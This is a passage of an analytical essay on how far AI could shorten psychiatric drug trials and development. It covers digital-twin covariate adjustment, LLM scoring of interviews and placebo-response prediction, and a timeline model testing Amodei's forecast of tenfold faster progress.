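Optimists' main example of a strong effect bringing speed is the COVID vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July 2020 and enrolled more than 43,000 people. By November, 170 had fallen ill with COVID, 162 on placebo and 8 on the vaccine. On 11 December the FDA gave the vaccine an emergency authorisation, which the law allows during a declared emergency and with less follow-up than usual. Full approval came in August 2021, about 16 months after the first human tests.

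The vaccine trial had a clear endpoint, because a laboratory test confirmed each case. Many people could guess from a sore arm or a fever that they had received the vaccine, so the blinding was imperfect here too. But their guesses couldn't turn a positive virus test negative, whereas psychiatric patients who guess that they received the drug can ​describe their symptoms differently to a rater.

Infections were also common in late 2020, so the trial had enough cases within months. A depression trial doesn't have to wait for people to fall ill, since its patients are already ill when it starts. Suitable patients are harder to find than you might expect given how many people have depression, but APPROACH needed only 222.

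Of the advantages COVID vaccines had, funding is the one psychiatry could most easily copy. The American government spent more than $10 billion on the vaccines and paid companies to build up production before anyone knew whether they worked. Companies overlapped trial phases that they would normally have run one after another. Similar funding could have avoided much of the delay before a company took on ketamine, and let MAPS open more trial sites and train more therapists. It would not have removed the legal restrictions on psychedelics or let the FDA determine how much of MDMA's effect came from patients knowing they had taken it.

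## How much time could AI take out of development?

A depression trial can last two years even though each patient takes part for only a few months. Clinical Trials Arena's *HMNC focuses on MDD subgroup following efficacy signal in Phase IIb trial* describes OLIVE, which compared the drug nelivaptan with placebo in 338 patients in eight European countries. Treatment lasted eight weeks, but the trial ran from May 2023 to April 2025. If the last patient started about eight weeks before the end, investigators spent about 21 months recruiting patients, at about 16 a month.

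Waiting for the body to respond adds less time to acute psychiatric trials than to trials in osteoporosis or ageing, where investigators may wait years for fractures or deaths. Most of the delay in acute psychiatric trials comes from work that people do, which AI could in principle speed up.

### Where the months go

Recruitment can be even slower at universities. EMBARC's four sites took from August 2011 to December 2015 to enrol 296 people (Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*). That is about 1.4 per site per month.

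| Part of a trial | What AI can do now | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Draft the protocol, help estimate how many patients the trial needs | Making the drug, meeting regulators |
| Approval of sites | Draft submissions, suggest sites likely to enrol well | Ethics reviews, contracts with hospitals |
| Recruitment | Search medical records for people who fit the entry rules | Finding people willing to join and perhaps get placebo |
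| Treatment | Very little | Six to eight weeks per patient |
| Rating | Score recorded interviews, check human scores | The interviews |
| Analysis | Clean the data, adjust for forecasts | Waiting for the last patient's results |
| Filing | Draft the application | The FDA's review, usually 8 to 12 months |

Few studies have measured how much time these uses save. In 2024, Jin and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that their system, TrialGPT, cut the time to check patients against trials' entry rules by about 43%. That saves staff time, but it shortens a trial only if it helps staff find more people who agree to join. Teslo expects such tools to do little to shorten timelines or cut costs without deep regulatory reform.

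Filing offers a smaller saving. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor, puts this stage at 1 to 1.5 years. If that includes the FDA's review, faster drafting could save a few months.

Relapse-prevention trials cannot produce a result until some patients fall ill again. Johnson & Johnson planned one for aticaprant with 660 patients at 77 sites in nine countries, according to the trial's listing on ctis.eu.

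The required year of safety data also sets a minimum length for human testing. If a company could enrol every patient on the first day, phase 1 might take three months and phase 2 six weeks. The year of safety data could start with phase 3, and a priority review would then take eight months, for a total of about two years.

### Forecasting each patient's outcome on placebo

Digital twins could shorten recruitment by reducing the number of patients a trial needs. In trial statistics, a digital twin is a computer forecast of how a particular patient would do without the new drug. A model trained on data from earlier trials makes the forecast using only what investigators know about the patient before they assign treatments, such as age and symptom scores.

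Suppose a model forecasts that one patient's HAMD score will fall by 12 points on placebo and another's by 4. Both take the drug and improve by 10 points, which is 2 points less than forecast for the first patient and 6 points more for the second. Statisticians use the forecasts to remove the predictable part of the variation between patients, which makes the drug's effect easier to detect.

The saving depends on r, the correlation between forecast and outcome. *Machine Learning Assisted Adjustment Boosts Efficiency of Exact Inference* (2024) gives the approximate rule that the number of patients falls by the share of variation the model explains, which is r²:

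patients needed = patients needed without the forecast × (1 − r²).

The table applies this to a two-group trial that would otherwise need 356 patients to detect an effect size of 0.3.

| r | Saving | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 342 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 299 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 228 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 128 |

At r = 0.4, a trial like OLIVE would need 54 fewer patients and finish recruiting about three and a half months sooner.

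A bad forecast does little harm, because the trial still assigns the drug at random. If the model is useless, the trial saves nothing, but a company that had already planned for fewer patients would have too few.

The European Medicines Agency accepted the method in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), which divides it into three steps: build the forecasting model, use its expected accuracy to set the size of the trial, and adjust for the forecasts in the final analysis. Companies can use the adjustment in the main analysis of phase 2 and 3 trials whose outcome is a continuous score, as most psychiatric outcomes are. The agency would not approve a standard way of building the model, because it could not tell whether good forecasts were possible in every disease. A company may enrol fewer patients if it allows for the forecasts being less accurate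 in the new trial and still enrols enough for the trial's other purposes.

The FDA's 2023 guidance recommends adjusting for characteristics that predict the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* interprets this as allowing forecasts from a model that the company fixes before anyone sees the results.

Acceptance in principle has not led to wide use. In May 2026, statisticians from European regulators told industry colleagues that they saw few submissions with combined forecasts of this kind, according to minutes from EFSPI (2026), a federation of drug industry statisticians. The regulators' statisticians disliked scores that nobody could interpret, and some doubted that trials should shrink at all, since companies also need patients for safety data and subgroup analyses. Their industry colleagues replied that a score used only to improve precision does not need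 to be interpretable, and that they preferred this way of shrinking a trial to narrowing the entry rules or changing the endpoint.

The regulators' point about safety matters in psychiatry because a company that enrols 57 fewer patients in one trial may have to make up the difference in another to reach the about 1,500 patients needed for safety data.

Much of the saving is available without AI. Shao, Lyu and colleagues reanalysed 50 trials from many fields, with 29,094 participants, in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (2026). Adjusting for ordinary measurements such as age and starting severity cut the variance of continuous outcomes by a median of 13.3%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.36. Machine learning added no precision, but here it learned only from each trial's own patients, not from earlier trials.

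In Alzheimer's disease, companies that reanalysed old trials with digital twins reported savings of 9% to 15%. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* notes that a much simpler method, which looks up the most similar past patients, did about as well.

A fair estimate of AI's contribution counts only the reduction beyond that ordinary adjustment. In the 356-patient example, simple adjustment would reduce the number to about 309, and a digital twin with r = 0.5 would reduce it to 267. AI would therefore account for about 42 of the 89 fewer patients needed.

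The psychiatric evidence is thin. Unlearn, the company that developed PROCOVA, announced models for schizophrenia and depression in *Unlearn Introduces Digital Twin Generators for Psychiatric Disorders* (Fuller, Viduya and colleagues, 2024). It trained the depression model on data from more than 5,000 patients in five trials. Unlearn tested both models on records kept out of training, but the announcement gives no figure for r and no result from a new trial. Both models also forecast how patients do on standard drugs, so they suit trials that add a new drug to existing treatment better than trials against placebo alone.

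Zhukovsky and colleagues tested whether forecasts carry over from one depression trial to another. They trained models on patients taking antidepressants and then tried to predict which of EMBARC's placebo patients would respond. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random responder above a random non-responder, so guessing scores 0.5. Using data from before treatment, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.68. Even 0.68 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 with whether a patient responds, which would give a saving of roughly 9%.

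Forecasts were usually better when the models also used patients' improvement in the first two weeks. But by then the drug may have started to work, so adjusting for that improvement would remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

### Letting software rate the patients

More reliable ratings would also reduce the number of patients a trial needs, by as much as a third in the earlier example. *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient* (Mofsen, Rodebaugh and colleagues, 2019) argues that clinicians add error because they drift from the scoring rules and let irrelevant impressions of a patient affect their judgement. It cites an analysis of 96 antidepressant trials that found higher placebo responses on clinicians' ratings than on patients' own.

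One AI program could score patients by the same rules at every site. That might let companies recruit faster by adding sites, without the inconsistency that more raters usually bring. It would also take scoring away from people who may have a reason to inflate a score so that a patient qualifies for the trial.

Language models already come close to human raters in small studies:

- *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* tested ChatGPT-4o on transcripts of interviews with ten people acting as depressed patients. Agreement on total HAMD scores was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 for experts. The model did worse on individual symptoms.
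- *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* used 374 transcripts from people at risk of schizophrenia. Agreement with human scores was 0.73, close to the 0.70 that an earlier study had found between two human raters. The model underestimated severity when the interviews were unstructured.
- *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models with 108 early-career clinicians on three simulated interviews. The best models did better than 64% of the clinicians, although the clinicians saw video and the models had only transcripts.

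These studies measure how well software matches human judgement, which is a poor test if human judgement is the source of the error. A better test would compare software and human ratings in a trial that includes an established drug and a placebo. If the software's scores differed more between drug and placebo than the human ratings did, companies could run smaller trials.

The FDA is considering one such tool, Deliberate AI's software, which analyses video interviews for signs of depression and anxiety. Fierce Biotech's *FDA accepts first AI algorithm to drug development tool pilot* reports that it was the first AI tool to enter ISTAND, the agency's programme for unusual drug development tools. Greenberg Traurig's *ISTAND Pilot Program Accepts First AI-Based Digital Health Technology* (2024) explains that the software is meant to make existing rating scales more reliable, and that the FDA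 will decide whether to qualify it only after seeing a full package of evidence.

Two years later, the company's chief executive was still presenting its plans to qualify the tool (Aafjes, 2026, *Qualification of Depression and Anxiety AI-COA through ISTAND*). The SEQUOIA-2 study will test whether the tool gives steady scores when symptoms are stable and detects when they change (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Validate the Temporal Stability and Responsiveness of AI-COA® for Depression and Anxiety*).

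Software can't solve functional unblinding, because its scores still depend on what patients say.

### Predicting who will respond to placebo

Researchers have also tried to identify the patients who will improve most on placebo. Khayretdinova, Pshonkovskaya and colleagues trained a neural network on EEG recordings from 141 EMBARC patients who took placebo (*Predicting Placebo Responses Using EEG and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2025). It reached an AUC of 0.73 on EMBARC patients who were not in the training data. The researchers could not find public EEG data from placebo patients in another trial, so nobody knows whether the prediction works outside EMBARC.

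A company could adjust its analysis for such a prediction, which would reduce the number of patients needed by a fraction r², as a digital twin does. It could also exclude likely responders, but excluding 30% of otherwise suitable patients means screening 43% more to fill a trial of the same size. That could lengthen recruitment unless the drug's effect is so much clearer in the remaining patients that the trial can be smaller.

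A third use is to keep everyone in the trial but give likely placebo responders less weight. *Interpreting clinical trial outcomes complicated by placebo response* (Gomeni, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) did this with two completed trials. It used neural networks to estimate each patient's chance of responding to placebo from how each symptom had changed between screening and the start of treatment. The table shows the benefit over placebo, in HAMD points for the first three rows and MADRS points for the last two.

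| Drug and daily dose | Usual analysis | Weighted analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Dasotraline 0.5 mg, depression | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Dasotraline 2 mg, depression | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Venlafaxine 150 mg, depression | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| SEP-4199 200 mg, bipolar depression | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| SEP-4199 400 mg, bipolar depression | 3.3 | 7.2 |

Gomeni and colleagues conclude that the method revealed a real benefit from SEP-4199 and confirmed that dasotraline didn't work, since dasotraline's results remained statistically insignificant. But the weighting added about three or four points to every comparison, including those for a drug that had shown no benefit.

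The likely reason is that the networks were trained on placebo patients from the same trials. The training data included most of those patients' outcomes, so the networks could identify the ones who improved and give them less weight. It didn't include outcomes for patients on the drugs. This would lower the average improvement in the placebo group and make almost any drug look better. A fair test would train the network on earlier trials and fix the weights before a new trial starts.

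Song, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Treatment Effects in Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trials*, warn that some weighted averages don't correspond to any clear question about patients. They propose measuring the placebo response directly. All participants would first take a placebo at home, believing it to be medication, with as little contact as in ordinary care. They would then enter a normal blinded trial, and statisticians would use both stages to estimate how well the drug would work under everyday conditions. So far the researchers have tested the idea only in simulations. The first stage would add weeks to each patient's participation, so the design might produce a clearer result but wouldn't necessarily produce it sooner.

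Khalsa and colleagues say that companies underuse EEG predictors when designing trials, but they also want the predictors tested in new trials because AI methods can overfit. None of the three methods appears to have shortened a psychiatric trial yet.

### A timeline from target to approval

How much could all this save for a new drug? The answer depends both on how long each attempt takes and on how many attempts fail. The calculation below makes these assumptions:

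- Choosing a target, designing a molecule and testing it in animals takes five years today and one year with AI. The Petrie-Flom Center article mentions a promise of drug design at ten times the current speed, but animal safety studies would still take months.
- Human trials take 6.3 years up to the application, the median for recent psychiatric drugs. Set-up and recruitment take 3.6 of those years. This split is a guess, guided by trials such as OLIVE.
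- The FDA's review takes one year.
- Of the drugs that enter human trials, 6.2% win approval, the figure that *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates with digital measures and biomarkers* gives.
- Companies keep the same number of programmes running and start a new one whenever one ends. AI shortens failed programmes in the same proportion as successful ones.

| | Today | AI speeds discovery only | AI also halves set-up and recruitment | AI also doubles phase 2 success |
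|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests (years) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trial set-up and recruitment (years) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Rest of human testing (years) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| FDA review (years) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Years per successful attempt** | **12.3** | **8.3** | **6.5** | **6.5** |
| **Attempts per success** | **16** | **16** | **16** | **8** |
| Parallel attempts for a 90% chance of a success | 36 | 36 | 36 | 18 |
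| Approvals per year, compared with today | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Companies can run drug development attempts at the same time, so needing 16 attempts per success doesn't make the process take 16 times as long. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* (2026) calculates that if each phase 2 trial has a 30% chance of success, ten running in parallel have a 2.8% chance of all failing. Formation Bio develops drugs that others discovered, so it has an interest in this argument. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which wasn't true of the 12 PDE10A inhibitors that reached the clinic, because they all relied on the same idea about the same enzyme.

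Attempts that build on earlier failures have to come one after another. Suppose a drug fails in phase 2, halfway through human testing, and the company starts again with a new target. Today, the second drug would be approved about 20 years after the first attempt began. Faster discovery alone would cut this to about 12 years, and adding faster recruitment would cut it to just under ten. Amodei allows for a few attempts at each problem, but even with both improvements, only two would fit in a decade.

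### How far this falls short of tenfold

Amodei's scenario of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years requires a tenfold increase in pace. In the most favourable case in the table, approvals rise 3.8-fold, so a decade at the new rate would bring as many approvals as 38 years at today's rate. The first decade would bring fewer, because the first drug to benefit from the whole process would arrive after 6.5 years. With 6.5 years at the old rate and 3.5 at the new one, the total would be about 20 years' worth. This is a slight underestimate, since AI would also help drugs already in trials. In all three cases, no drug that started from a new target would be approved in the first five years.

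Approvals are a crude measure of progress, since one cure would be worth more than many modestly effective drugs. But comparing approvals shows which assumptions matter most. Faster recruitment can't close the gap, because even if set-up and recruitment took no time, an attempt would still last 4.7 years and approvals would rise only 2.6-fold without a better success rate.

If phase 2 success doubled, companies could reach the tenfold rate by starting five times as many programmes in human trials each year. They would then need about five times as many trial patients a year, and the field already struggles to find enough.

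Otherwise, about 33% of drugs entering human trials would have to win approval if an attempt takes 6.5 years, compared with 6.2% now. Better phase 2 results alone would probably not be enough. If psychiatry's phase 2 success rate is near the 28.9% for all drugs, raising it to 100% would increase approvals only about 3.5-fold.

Doubling the phase 2 success rate is already ambitious. Even programmes that used biomarkers to choose patients, most of them for cancer drugs, had a phase 2 success rate of only 46.9%, compared with 28.8% for other programmes.

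Confirming that AI had achieved such a gain would also take years. Formation Bio notes that a company would need at least six successes in ten phase 2 trials to show that it beats a 30% success rate, and each trial can take two to four years. A company whose true rate was 60% would have only about a 63% chance of reaching six successes.

Amodei's best reply is that better drugs would improve both the success rate and the speed, since trials need far fewer patients to detect large effects. If effects were very large and recruitment almost instant, each attempt would take about three years, with one year for discovery and the minimum of two for testing and review. About one drug in seven would then have to get from its first human trial to approval for a tenfold increase. If drugs keep their present modest effects, Amodei's forecast needs about one in three. The current rate is about one in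 16, so the biggest change needed is in how well researchers can predict what works in patients.
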